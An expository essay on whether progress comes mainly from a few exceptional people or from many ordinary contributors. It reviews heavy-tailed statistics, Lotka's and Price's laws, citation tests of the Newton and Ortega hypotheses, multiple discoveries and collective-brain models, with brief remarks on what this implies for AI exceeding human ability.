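# Whether a few outstanding people or many ordinary ones drive progress, and what the spread of human ability implies for AI

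## Bell curves, heavy tails and what each says about the people at the top

Some people credit most progress in science, technology and the economy to a small number of exceptional researchers, inventors and founders. Others see it as the accumulated work of a great many people, with the famous names mostly marking where that work came together. Both sides can cite statistics. Scores on ability tests cluster around the average and quickly become rarer on either side, which suggests that the best people are only somewhat better than the merely good. Records of achievement show a much more uneven spread. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a research review by Daniel and Todd, reports that among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 0.5% make up more than two-thirds of the total market value. These figures also interest AI forecasters, who sometimes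 use the differences between people to estimate how far a machine might exceed the best of them.

### Ability, output and outcome

Much of the confusion comes from using "performance" to mean several different quantities. A scientist's ability is what she can do on a kind of task, such as designing an experiment that settles a question, leaving aside luck, fame and the size of her laboratory. Her output is what she produces, usually measured in papers. The outcome is what she gets for those papers, such as citations, prizes or a better post.

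These quantities need not have the same distribution. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a careers organisation's summary of the same review, points out that a few scientists could collect most of the citations even if scientific ability varied little, simply because everyone cites the paper that already has the most. A reader who commented on Daniel and Todd's review argued that even if the best applicant's work will draw a thousand more citations than the runner-up's, a funder should not necessarily pay a thousand more for it. The runner-up's work may be almost as good, and the best applicant may end up using it.

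80,000 Hours distinguishes observed performance from predicted performance, which is what one could have expected of a person in advance. It gives the example of a lottery, where outcomes are extremely unequal although every ticket had the same chance beforehand. Employers and funders need to know predicted performance, but most published data record observed performance.

### Three distributions

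The normal distribution is the bell curve. Its height at a value x is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2s²), where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread. Because the distance from the mean is squared inside an exponential, the curve drops towards zero very fast. About one case in 740 lies more than 3 SD above the mean, and about one in a billion lies more than 6 SD above it. In a simulation in QuantEcon's online lecture *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, a million random draws from a standard normal distribution ranged from −4.92 to 4.90 SD. Adult height roughly follows a bell curve. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, by the physicist M. E. J. Newman, gives the heights of the tallest and shortest men on record as 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8.

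A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm has a normal one. How unequal the distribution is depends on σ, the SD of the logarithm. Moving up by one SD multiplies the quantity by e^σ instead of adding a fixed amount, so with σ = 1 a person 1 SD above the median produces 2.7 times the median, and a person 3 SD above produces 20 times. The mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, or 1.65 times when σ = 1 and 7.4 times when σ = 2, so when σ is large the great majority of people are below average.

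In a power law, the share of cases above x is (x_min/x)^α, where x_min is the smallest value at which the law holds and α sets how fast the tail shrinks. Doubling x divides the number of cases above it by 2^α, and it does so whether one starts at ten papers or at a thousand. Newman shows that no other distribution looks the same at every scale. City sizes come close: the ratio of the largest American city to the smallest town is at least 150,000. A smaller α means a heavier tail. At α = 2 or below the distribution has no finite variance, and at α = 1 or below it has no finite mean, which in practice means that averages jump about from one sample to the next because a single enormous case can dominate any of them. (Newman and many others define the exponent from the height of the curve instead of from the share above x, and their α is larger by one.)

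The three also differ in how much the best member's output rises as the group grows. Under a power law, the largest value expected among n people rises as n^(1/α), so with α = 2 the best member of a group ten times as large should be about three times as productive. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of a fifth of the mean, the one-in-a-hundred person produces 147% of the average, and the one-in-a-billion person only 220%.

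### Adding effects and multiplying them

The normal distribution turns up so often because of the central limit theorem. The sum of many small independent effects, none of them dominant, is close to normal whatever the distribution of each effect. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, also describe a less familiar multiplicative version, in which the product of many small independent positive effects is close to lognormal. This version follows from the first because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

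The same advantages can produce very different gaps between people, depending on whether their effects add or multiply. Suppose, as an invented example, that twenty independent factors affect a researcher's work (memory, patience, a good supervisor and so on) and that each is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Everyone starts from 100. In the additive case, each favourable factor adds 5 and each unfavourable one subtracts 5. In the multiplicative case, each favourable factor multiplies the score by 1.25 and each unfavourable one divides it by 1.25. A person with ten favourable and ten unfavourable factors scores 100 in both cases. About one person in 170 has sixteen or more favourable factors, and a person with exactly sixteen scores 160 in the additive case and about 1,455 in the multiplicative case. The SD is a little over a fifth of the mean in the additive case, and σ is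 almost exactly 1 in the multiplicative case.

Multiplying factors does not always produce a large gap, though. With two factors, each with a standard deviation of 15% of its mean, the top 1% of people produce about 1.6% of the total, hardly more than if the factors were added. The size of the gap depends on the number of factors and the spread of each. Power laws have no equally simple explanation; Newman reviews several unrelated mechanisms that generate them.

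### The share of the top 1%

For each distribution, a short formula gives the share of the total that comes from the most productive 1% of people. In these formulas, p is the top fraction (here 0.01), and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which that fraction begins on a bell curve (here 2.33). The height of the standard bell curve at z is φ(z), and the area under it to the left of z is Φ(z).

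For a normal distribution, the members of the top group lie on average φ(z)/p standard deviations above the mean, which for the top 1% comes to 2.67. Multiplying their average output by their number and dividing by everyone's output gives

share = p + (SD/mean) × φ(z).

If output follows a bell curve with an SD of a fifth of the mean, the top 1% produce about 1.5% of the total. That share cannot rise much further if output cannot be negative. For such quantities, Limpert and Stahel recommend subtracting two SDs from the mean. If the result is below zero, the normal curve is the wrong description. They apply this check to published insulin levels in rats, with a mean of 296 and an SD of 172, for which a normal curve would imply that 4% of the animals had negative insulin levels. A bell curve that passes the check has an SD of at most half the mean, which caps the top 1% share at about 2.3%.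 A much larger reported share in effect rules out an ordinary bell curve for that quantity.

The lognormal case needs one trick. To find a share of output instead of a share of people, weight each person by what they produce. Weighting a bell curve by e^(σt) turns out, after completing the square, to slide the whole curve to the right by σ and leave its shape alone. The share is then the part of the shifted curve that lies beyond z:

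share = Φ(σ − z).

This comes to about 9% for σ = 1 and 37% for σ = 2.

For a power law, weighting by output lowers the exponent by one. The fraction of people above x is (x_min/x)^α and the fraction of the total that they hold is (x_min/x)^(α − 1). Eliminating x gives

share = p^(1 − 1/α),

which Newman derives in his own notation for the distribution of wealth. It holds only for α above 1. The familiar "80/20 rule", on which a fifth of the people hold four-fifths of the total, corresponds to α = 1.16, and at that value the top 1% hold 53%.

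| Distribution | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, SD a fifth of the mean | 14% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 39% | 9% | 0.3% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 76% | 37% | 4% |
| Power law, α = 1.16 | 73% | 53% | 28% |

In the last two rows, the top tenth hold slightly more of the total under the wide lognormal than under the power law, but the top ten-thousandth hold 4% under the lognormal and 28% under the power law. Under the power law, the top hundredth of any top group hold the same fraction of that group's total. The top 1% hold 53% of everything, and the top hundredth of that 1% hold 53% of what the 1% hold. Under a lognormal, this fraction shrinks in higher groups. Two people could therefore agree that the top tenth of scientists do three-quarters of the work and still disagree by a factor of seven about how much the top ten-thousandth do.

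### High variance, heavy tails, and how heavy

Daniel and Todd stress that large differences between people don't imply a heavy-tailed distribution, or vice versa. If half the workers in a trade produce nothing and the other half produce 200 units each, the spread is enormous, with a standard deviation as large as the mean, but there are no outliers and the top 1% produce exactly 2% of the total. If output instead follows a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (σ = 0.83), the top 1% produce nearly 7%. A good worker is worth hiring over a bad one in both trades, but only in the second is it worth searching further after finding a good one, because the best person seen so far is a poor guide to the best who might turn up.

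The technical definition does not help much with such decisions. *Economic Networks* (Stachurski and Sargent, 2022) defines the distribution of a quantity X as light-tailed if the average of e^(tX) is finite for at least one positive t, and heavy-tailed otherwise. Roughly, a heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Every lognormal is therefore heavy-tailed, however small its σ. But with σ = 0.1, the top 1% produce only 1.3% of the total, less than under the light-tailed bell curve in the table. So even if talents multiply and output is therefore lognormal and heavy-tailed, it does not follow that the top few people matter enormously.

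For this reason Daniel and Todd advise asking how heavy the tail is within the range that matters, rather than whether a distribution is heavy-tailed. One could, for instance, state the top 1%'s share of the total or compare the top 1% with the median. In the fields where observed performance looked heavy-tailed to them, that share ran from about 4% to over 80%, so one learns very little from the label alone. They also caution that the choice of population matters. The wealth of all citizens and the wealth of billionaires have different distributions, and a figure for one is a poor guide to the other. The same is true of "all scientists" and "scientists with a chair at a leading university".

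### Telling one tail from another

Although the table's last two rows differ so much, it is hard to tell from data which is right. The traditional method is to plot the data with logarithmic scales on both axes, where a power law appears as a straight line. A lognormal appears as a parabola on the same axes, but when σ is large the parabola bends so gently that a section of it looks straight. Real data cover only a section, and the far end, where the curves separate, contains the fewest cases.

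Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, test for a power law with a statistical procedure instead of a ruler on a graph. They estimate where the power law begins and what its exponent is, then generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law and count how often these fit it worse than the real data do. If that happens in no more than a tenth of cases, they reject the power law. Otherwise, they compare it with rival distributions to see which makes the observed data more probable. In trials on artificial data with samples of 100, the first test could not reject a power law even when the numbers came from a lognormal or an exponential distribution.

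Clauset and colleagues then applied the procedure to 24 real data sets that others had described as power laws, and ruled out a power law for seven. Two of the other 17 concern science. One counts the papers of some 401,000 mathematicians, who averaged about 7 each, with a maximum of 1,416. The other counts citations to some 415,000 papers from 1981, which averaged 16 each, with a maximum of 8,904. In both cases a power law fitted acceptably, but a lognormal fitted almost exactly as well. The power law also described only the 988 mathematicians with about 133 papers or more, a quarter of one percent of the total, and the 0.8% of papers with about 160 citations or more. In general, they found it "extremely difficult" to tell the two forms apart without a very large data set.

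The part of a distribution that researchers examine has influenced the shape they report. Sinha and Pan (2007), in *How a "Hit" is Born*, examined popularity data that included film earnings, magazine circulation and citations to scientific journals. Earlier studies had mostly fitted a power law to the upper tail, but Sinha and Pan often found that a lognormal fitted the whole range better. By their account, the physicist Sidney Redner first reported a power-law tail in citations and later, with 110 years of papers from the *Physical Review* journals, found that a lognormal fitted better. A distribution can be very unequal without following a power law. For citations to about 5,500 journals, Sinha and Pan estimated σ = 1.75 for the lognormal, which by the formula above would put 28% of all citations in the top 1% of journals.

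The choice between the two curves hardly matters for describing people already in the data, since the top 1% share can simply be counted, but it matters a great deal for predicting beyond the data. Clauset and colleagues give the example of great earthquakes, where two curves that no test can separate within the observed range may give very different predictions outside it. The same problem arises with people. A power law can be chosen to agree with a lognormal with σ = 1 at two points, so that under both the one-in-a-hundred person produces about 10 times the median and the one-in-a-thousand person about 22 times. A study of a few thousand people would be very unlikely to tell the two apart. But at one in a million, the lognormal gives 116 times the median and the power law 217, and at one in a billion the figures are roughly 400 and 2,150.

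Because the data are often not enough to identify the distribution, Clauset and colleagues recommend asking which mechanism could have produced them. This is reasonable, but it means that confident claims about the very best people usually rest on a theory of how achievement comes about, and only partly on measurement.

### Where the views part

People who credit progress to a few and people who credit it to many agree on this arithmetic. They disagree about which curve describes ability itself, and about how much of the extra inequality in output and outcomes comes from small advantages that multiply, or from luck and attention. They also disagree about whether others fill the gap when a top contributor is missing, and whether good work depends more on rare brilliant moves or on avoiding bad ones. The answers determine how much we can infer from the spread of human ability about the room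 above the best human, where AI systems may come to operate.

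## The case that a few outstanding people drive progress

In lectures of 1840, the Scottish historian Thomas Carlyle called the history of the world "but the biography of great men". His great men included prophets, poets and rulers. Francis Galton, who pioneered the statistical study of heredity, made the idea quantitative. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he assumed that natural ability follows a bell curve and used "eminent" for about 250 men in every million, or those more than about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. He also thought that people of such ability nearly always become eminent, whatever stands in their way. If he was right, we can judge people's ability by their outcomes, and the people who mattered are the ones who became famous.

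Sociologists later narrowed the claim to science. Jonathan Cole's *Patterns of Intellectual Influence in Scientific Research* (1970) proposed that relatively few scientists are responsible for the advance of science. Supporters call this the Newton hypothesis, after Newton's remark to Robert Hooke that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. It holds that these few scientists build mostly on one another's work. Many historians had instead pictured a pyramid, with the great discoverers standing on the small findings of thousands of forgotten colleagues. The rival Ortega hypothesis likewise gives much of the credit to average researchers.

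People who hold this view differ widely on how few people drive progress. Nintil, a blog that has reviewed this literature, quotes the physicist Lee Smolin, who thinks perhaps two dozen theorists are pursuing visionary programmes of their own on quantum gravity and quantum theory. Donald Braben, who writes on research funding, assumes about 300 transformative researchers for the whole twentieth century. He thinks almost every serious researcher could do transformative work at some point but very few try, so he does not credit these 300 with rare gifts. Nintil itself estimates that the elite make up 1 to 5% of working scientists. Of the 15 million people who published something between 1996 and 2011, 5% would be 750,000, far more than the few great men Carlyle had in mind.

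### Lotka's law and Price's law

The first numerical support came from counts of papers. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka went through the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts* and counted the entries against each name beginning with A or B, crediting joint papers to the senior author alone. He made a second count from a historical table of physics. In both, the number of authors fell roughly with the square of the number of papers:

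authors with n papers = (authors with one paper) / n².

For every 100 authors with one paper, there are then 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. The reciprocals of the squares add up to π²/6, so those with only one paper make up 6/π² of all authors, or 61%. In the notation used above, this is a power law with α = 1.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, proposed a simpler rule in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963): the number of people who write half of a field's papers is the square root of its total number of authors. In a field of 100 authors, ten people would write half the papers. Lotka's law gives nearly the same answer if we assign each author the largest number of papers the law allows at their rank.

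| Authors, by rank | Papers each | Papers in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th | 61, 30, 20, 15, 12 | 138 |
| 6th to 10th | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 40 |
| 11th to 39th | 6 to 2 | 83 |
| 40th to 100th | 1 | 61 |

The top ten write 178 of the 322 papers, or 55%. In a field of 10,000 authors, the square root is 100, which is only 1% of the field. The same calculation shows that the top 100 write a little over half of the papers. Price's law therefore follows approximately from Lotka's, but only if Lotka's holds all the way up to the most prolific author, who writes nearly a fifth of the papers in the smaller field.

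Lotka did not test the law that far. According to *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016), he cut the most prolific authors from the data before fitting exponents of 1.888 for chemistry and 2.021 for physics. The law has held up fairly well as a rough description of the rest. *Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity* (2021) counts 23,767 authors who published on brain concussion, of whom 70% wrote one paper, 14% two and 6% three, where the inverse-square law predicts 61%, 15% and 7%. The paper reports a good fit, but the gap is about ten times larger than the usual statistical test allows for a sample of that size. Results in other fields are mixed. The review in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity* (2021) reports that the law failed for library science and for nutrition research in Bangladesh, but held for computer science when the data came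 from a large collection of journals.

The evidence for Price's law is weaker. *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"* turned the law into a precise model and found no empirical support for it. To fit the law, the top 633 of the 401,000 mathematicians in Clauset and colleagues' data would have had to write an average of about 2,200 papers each, but even the most prolific wrote only 1,416.

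So a few people do write a large part of the literature, though in big fields a smaller part than Price's rule implies. This is weak evidence about talent, because Price's 1976 paper *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* showed that a process in which success breeds further success can generate an inverse-square law. A count of papers also gives a trivial note the same weight as a revolutionary paper. Counting highly cited papers is more informative. According to a figure that Nintil takes from work by John Ioannidis and colleagues, the 1% of scientists who published in every year from 1996 to 2011 account for 40% of all papers, but for 87% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations.

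### Whose work the important papers cite

If the Newton hypothesis is true, important papers should mainly cite other leading scientists. Jonathan and Stephen Cole (1972) tested this on American university physicists in *The Ortega Hypothesis*. They took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked up the people whose work it cited. Nintil reports that physicists at nine leading departments, 21% of the profession, received 60% of the citations, while the 26% with at least one honorific award received 70%, and a much-cited 8% received 43%. The Coles also found that even minor papers in the *Physical Review* disproportionately cited eminent scientists. In 1966, 80% of the papers the journal had published in 1963 had four citations or fewer, and 47% had one or none.

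The Coles also considered whether fame was inflating citation counts. Physicists who had won a Nobel Prize in the five years up to 1961 averaged 42 citations in that year's index, while those who would win one in the next few years averaged 62. From this, the Coles concluded that the citations reflected the quality of the work and owed little to the prize.

From this the Coles drew the "tentative conclusion" that science could manage with fewer scientists. They acknowledged that 15 to 20% of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite, but argued that such work is easy to replace. Murray Gell-Mann, a leading theorist of particle physics, would be hard to replace, they wrote, but a scientist whom he cites once would not. They answered the objection that ordinary scientists also teach the great ones by saying that 80% of American Nobel laureates had taken their doctorates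 at nine universities. They did worry that a smaller profession might put off some brilliant recruits. Dixon (1972) was less careful in *Shoddy research*, an article in the *Spectator*, writing that the Coles had "demolished" the belief in the humble contributor and asking why one should not curb the numbers of the unproductive.

Part of the result is close to circular, because most references are to much-cited work and a reference picked at random will usually be one of these. If citations to physicists follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 1.2, the formula given earlier implies that the top 8% of physicists receive 42% of citations. That is almost exactly the Coles' figure, and it would hold whether or not great physicists especially needed one another's work. The figures for departments and awards are better evidence, although appointments and awards also depend partly on citations.

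Others repeated the test. *A Contribution to the Dispute on the Ortega Hypothesis* (Kretschmer and Müller, 1990) lists studies of criminology and American sociology with the same result, and one of Dutch physicists in which the tendency was too weak to reject the Ortega hypothesis completely. The paper's own data suggest another reason why eminent scientists might cite each other. In three of the four journals examined, authors at every level of output cited people with about as many publications as themselves more often than chance would predict, much as people in any ranked group mix with their equals. That could explain why leading physicists cite each other, but not the Coles' finding that minor papers cite them too.

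Later data did not support the 1972 paper's policy conclusion. In 1985 Stephen Cole and G. S. Meyer followed physicists whom American departments had hired as assistant professors between 1963 and 1975, a period when hiring rose and then fell. Of those who started in 1963–65, 45% received no citations in eleven years. But the proportion whose work was cited stayed about the same whether departments were hiring many people or few. If the extra recruits had been surplus, that proportion should have dropped when hiring was high. Cole and Meyer concluded that the advance of science depends on how many people enter it. Nintil answers that most of the added physicists still had little impact, so science could do without them if they could be identified in advance. Identifying them in advance would be very hard.

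Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, ran the test on a far larger scale, using some 870,000 papers from 2003 and their 9.8 million references to work published since 1996. They ranked both the citing and the cited papers by the citations each received in the five years after publication. This design avoids most of the circularity because it compares groups of citing papers. Highly cited papers and other papers should cite middling work equally often if the Ortega hypothesis holds, whereas the highly cited ones should cite the top 1% more if the Newton hypothesis holds.

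In all four broad fields that Bornmann and colleagues examined, top papers cited other top papers more than less-cited papers did. In the life sciences, by Nintil's reading of the graph, more than half of the references in top papers were to other top papers. The differences were large in the life and health sciences, much smaller in the physical sciences, and smallest in the social sciences, where the database covered only 3% of the references. To check whether researchers were simply citing papers that were already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, whose later success nobody could yet know. The pattern hardly changed, though researchers writing in 2003 could still see who had written a paper and which journal had published it. A crowded, fashionable speciality might also produce the pattern, since its papers attract many citations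 and cite one another.

Bornmann and colleagues suggested that it might make sense to concentrate research funding on groups with a record of high-impact work, especially in the life and health sciences. But they observed that top papers cite a lot of middling work, and that we can't know whether the top papers would have been possible without it.

### What reference lists leave out

All these tests assume that a paper's references show what it depended on. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts denied this. In *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), they compared papers with the earlier work that had influenced them and found that very little of the influence appeared in the references; Kretschmer and Müller quote their figure of about 15%. For example, if a paper builds on ten others, later authors who draw on all eleven may cite only that paper. In *Testing the Ortega hypothesis*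 (1987), they dismissed the citation tests' results as "artifactual" and recommended suspending any policy based on them.

Defenders of citation analysis reply that the measure only has to be roughly right. Nintil adds a better argument, that the missing citations probably belong to the same few people. If biologists cited the original paper every time they mentioned PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, a paper that is already famous would gain even more citations.

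Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, have since tested something close to this. They used machine learning to find phrases in physics papers that refer unmistakably to one discovery, such as "quantum discord", and counted as hidden citations the times a paper used the phrase without citing the discovery's foundational paper. On average, these foundational papers had about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones, and the 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation had 8.8 times as many. The foundational papers were already famous, with an average of 434 ordinary citations against 1.4 for all the physics papers in the collection, so counting hidden citations would give even more of the credit to the most-cited papers.

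Many of the citations that do appear reflect little influence. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their own references, and 54% of these had influenced them little or not at all. Citations to the most-cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence, so raw counts understate how much those papers matter. Some of that influence comes from status. In an experiment within the survey, authors who were shown a paper's low citation count thought less of the paper. Researchers also read papers with a poor reputation more superficially.

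These findings answer the MacRobertses only for named, published discoveries. They do not cover a colleague's advice, a technician's adjustment to an instrument or a failed experiment that saved somebody else a year, because none of these leaves a phrase that an algorithm can find.

### Strong links and weak links

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni defends a related view without counting citations. In *Science is a strong-link problem*, an essay in Experimental History, he distinguishes weak-link problems, where overall quality depends on the worst items, from strong-link problems, where it depends on the best. Food safety is a weak-link problem because one poisonous product can kill. Music is a strong-link problem because people listen to what they like and ignore the rest. He argues that science is also a strong-link problem. Scientists abandoned phlogiston, the luminiferous ether and the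 reading of character from bumps on the skull, and kept better theories. If a field is worth as much as its best result, a hundred worthless papers don't reduce its value. He therefore objects to peer review and to large replication projects. Peer review takes some 15,000 years of work every year, and reviewers who try to keep out the worst research also reject the strangest and best.

This argument is about works more than people. The best result in each decade could come from a different, previously unremarkable person. If nobody can predict who that will be, the way to improve the best result is to let more people try. Someone who accepts Mastroianni's premise therefore has a reason to reject the Coles' proposal to shrink the profession.

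The premise also requires that users can tell good work from bad. Listeners know at once whether they like a song, but a doctor cannot tell from a paper that its data are unsound. In 2011 the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam dismissed the cardiologist Don Poldermans for scientific misconduct. His trials had supported giving patients beta-blockers before surgery, which European guidelines recommended for some patients. Sonia Bouri and colleagues pooled the other trials in 2013 and found that starting the drugs before surgery raised deaths within 30 days by 27%. Psychiatric geneticists lost years without any fraud, publishing hundreds of studies on a handful of genes that supposedly affected the risk of depression. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues showed, with samples of up to several hundred thousand people, that these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than genes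 picked at random.

The Coles' 1972 paper rests on a passage from the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, found that the Coles had altered the passage and cited the wrong page. Later writers, including several experts on citation, copied these small errors for two decades, apparently without consulting Ortega's book.

Mastroianni's essay in Experimental History allows for such cases. He writes that bad ideas waste resources and frauds mislead "temporarily", and that the better idea may need longer than a human lifetime to win. He is probably right over centuries, but patients need the answer now, and in both medical examples it came from the kind of systematic checking that he considers pointless. A commenter on the essay sensibly suggested that science is a strong-link problem when the aim is a leap in understanding, but that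 much of it answers small practical questions, such as whether a common drug works, and there the average quality matters.

### Concentrated credit and replaceable people

Even if citations measured influence perfectly, they would not show how much a scientist had added. A person's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them, and it can be small even when the credit is large. Suppose two laboratories are about to identify the same enzyme, one in March and the other in April. The March laboratory publishes first and collects nearly all the citations, but without it the discovery would have come only a month later.

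The Coles understood this, which is why they wrote about how many "functional equivalents" a scientist has, but their data didn't measure that number. Their example, Gell-Mann, is also awkward, because Yuval Ne'eman independently arrived at the same classification of particles in 1961, and George Zweig at the idea of quarks in 1964. These multiple discoveries show that we can't infer from Gell-Mann's citations how hard he was to replace. They don't prove that he was easy to replace, since the others might have taken longer to persuade physicists or done less with the ideas afterwards.

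The Coles' argument about ordinary scientists also has a gap, because each little-known scientist may have many equivalents while the group as a whole remains indispensable. Similarly, a hospital can replace any one of its nurses within weeks but would close if it lost them all.

Supporting the Newton hypothesis therefore requires evidence that when a leading scientist is missing, others fill the gap slowly or badly, and that the loss is much greater than when an ordinary scientist with similar resources is missing. Reference lists cannot provide this evidence, but deaths and political dismissals come much closer to a test because they have removed leading scientists for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

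## The case that progress comes from many ordinary contributors

The Ortega hypothesis comes from *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), in which Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to "the work of men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". He attributed this to what he called mechanisation. Methods in physics and biology had become so reliable that a person could apply them mechanically to one small problem and get plenty of results without understanding their foundations. Ortega did not admire such specialists, and he thought physics still needed an occasional Newton or Einstein to unify it again. When the Coles turned the passage into a testable hypothesis, they kept only the claim that ordinary scientists contribute a great deal.

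Most citation tests went against that claim, but discoveries that several people made independently are better evidence of how replaceable a scientist is.

### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. It included calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They accepted Galton's bell curve of natural ability but drew the opposite conclusion from it. If inherited ability hardly changes over a few centuries, every large population contains enough able people at any time, and differences in ability cannot explain why an invention arrives when it does. But existing knowledge grows quickly, and once it includes the parts of an invention, such as boats and steam engines for the steamboat,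 somebody will combine them.

The sociologist Robert Merton took the argument further in 1961. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 discoveries made independently by more than one person, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. He argued that discoveries with a single author are what need explaining, since many of them would have had more if others had continued their work. When a result appears in print, rivals who were close to it stop and leave no trace. Merton thought the argument covered geniuses too. In some 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers, he found at least 32 discoveries that a total of 30 other scientists had also made. On this account, a great scientist does alone what would otherwise take a group of people, but someone else could have made each discovery.

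Merton's counts do not prove that discoveries are inevitable, because chance alone could produce something similar. Price compared scientists to blindfolded men picking apples from a tree, some of whom will reach for the same apple. If μ is the average number of people who reach each discovery, the share of discoveries with exactly k discoverers is

e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, and under it the ratio of double to triple discoveries is 3/μ. Merton's 179 and 51 give μ ≈ 0.85. At that value, two or more people make 21% of the discoveries within reach, one person makes 36%, and nobody makes the remaining 43% during the period. Merton's data are therefore compatible with people missing over two-fifths of what they could have found, even though the data look like proof that discoveries are inevitable. The model underestimates how often many people make the same discovery.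 It predicts about 11 discoveries with four discoverers, where Merton had 17, and less than one with six or more, where he had several. So some discoveries probably were close to inevitable, and those tend to be the famous ones.

More recent estimates of how often discoveries are duplicated depend heavily on what is counted. Michaël Bikard (2020) looked for papers that later authors regularly cite together for the same finding, and identified 578 simultaneous discoveries in recent science. In a survey that Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, about three-fifths of American scientists said that somebody had anticipated them at least once. Yet fewer than one in a hundred US patent applications led to the formal proceedings that the patent office used to hold when two applicants claimed the same invention. Part of the gap arises because patent law defines "the same invention" narrowly. The survey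 figure also reflects whole careers, over which small risks add up. A scientist who writes 30 papers, each with a 3% chance of being beaten to publication, has a 60% chance of being beaten at least once. Many scientists can therefore experience duplication even if the great majority of individual results have no duplicate.

### Duplicates that differ, and duplicates that come late

Critics of the lists object that discoveries grouped under one label often differ. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that Ogburn and Thomas had treated whole classes of machine as one invention. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, studied a dozen people who arrived at the conservation of energy in the first half of the nineteenth century, and found that no two of them had said the same thing. They looked like co-discoverers only after later physicists had worked out the principle. If one of them had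 been missing, the field would still have had the principle but might have lacked a useful way of approaching it.

A replacement may also take a long time to arrive. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists ignored them until several botanists reached similar results in 1900. Mendel's laws count as a multiple discovery, even though the second came 34 years after the first. The value of being first is roughly the discovery's yearly benefit times the number of years it came sooner. If a treatment saves 10,000 lives a year and a rival would have found it two years later, its discoverer has saved 20,000 people despite being replaceable.

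Mendel's case, however, is awkward for both sides, because biology had a genius in 1866 and nobody took up his work.

### The collective brain

Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, propose in *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016) that innovation comes mainly from luck, recombining existing ideas and making small improvements. In their account, its rate depends on how many people can learn from one another, how accurately they learn and how much they differ.

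A model that Henrich published in 2004 shows how this could work without any geniuses. In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most of them fall short, and the most likely result is a skill α below the model's. But copies vary, with a spread β, and now and then a learner misremembers a step or adds something from another craft and ends up better than the teacher. The next generation copies that person. For the bell-like but slightly lopsided distribution that Henrich assumed, the expected change in skill per generation is

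β × (ln N + 0.577) − α.

Skill therefore grows only if the population is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), and a smaller group gradually loses what it knows. When α is five times β, the threshold is 83 people. It rises to 616 for a harder skill, with α seven times β, and to about 4,550 when the ratio is nine.

N counts only people who are in contact. Four isolated villages of 200 people would each lose the skill that needs 616 people, but the same 800 people would improve it if they could all learn from one another. Anything that lowers the average loss α, such as writing or apprenticeship, makes progress easier, but perfect copying would leave no variation for the next generation to select from.

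Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) has a simpler example of how contact can outweigh ability. In a tribe of geniuses, each person has a one-in-ten chance of devising an invention in a lifetime but only one friend to learn from. In a second tribe, each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance but ten friends. Each friend who has the invention passes it on half the time. The share of geniuses who eventually have it, p, satisfies p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5p, so p is about 18%. In the second tribe the share is 99.9%, although almost none of its members devised the invention alone.

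The evidence for the theory is mixed. In a 2014 experiment by Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues, each generation of participants learned an image-editing task from the one before. After ten generations, those who could learn from five people did much better than those who could learn from one. Henrich also used his model to explain why Tasmanians had an unusually simple set of tools when Europeans arrived. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and it had only a few thousand inhabitants. Krist Vaesen and colleagues replied in 2016 that such models work only under implausible conditions and that their predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic record.

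People who credit progress to a few could accept much of this model, since progress in each generation depends on the single best learner. Henrich treats that person as lucky, so someone else will probably do best next time. If the same able people did best every time, the formula would still favour large populations, but the reason would be that their ablest members are more able. The model shows that progress does not require geniuses, but it can't show that actual progress happened without them.

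### Hanson's case for many small gains

The economist Robin Hanson argues from the size of innovations rather than from the people who make them. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, he said that most innovation consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then. He gave the example of locomotives. The performance of the best one available has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the largest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. Big ideas also need many small ones before they work, which spreads their effect over time.

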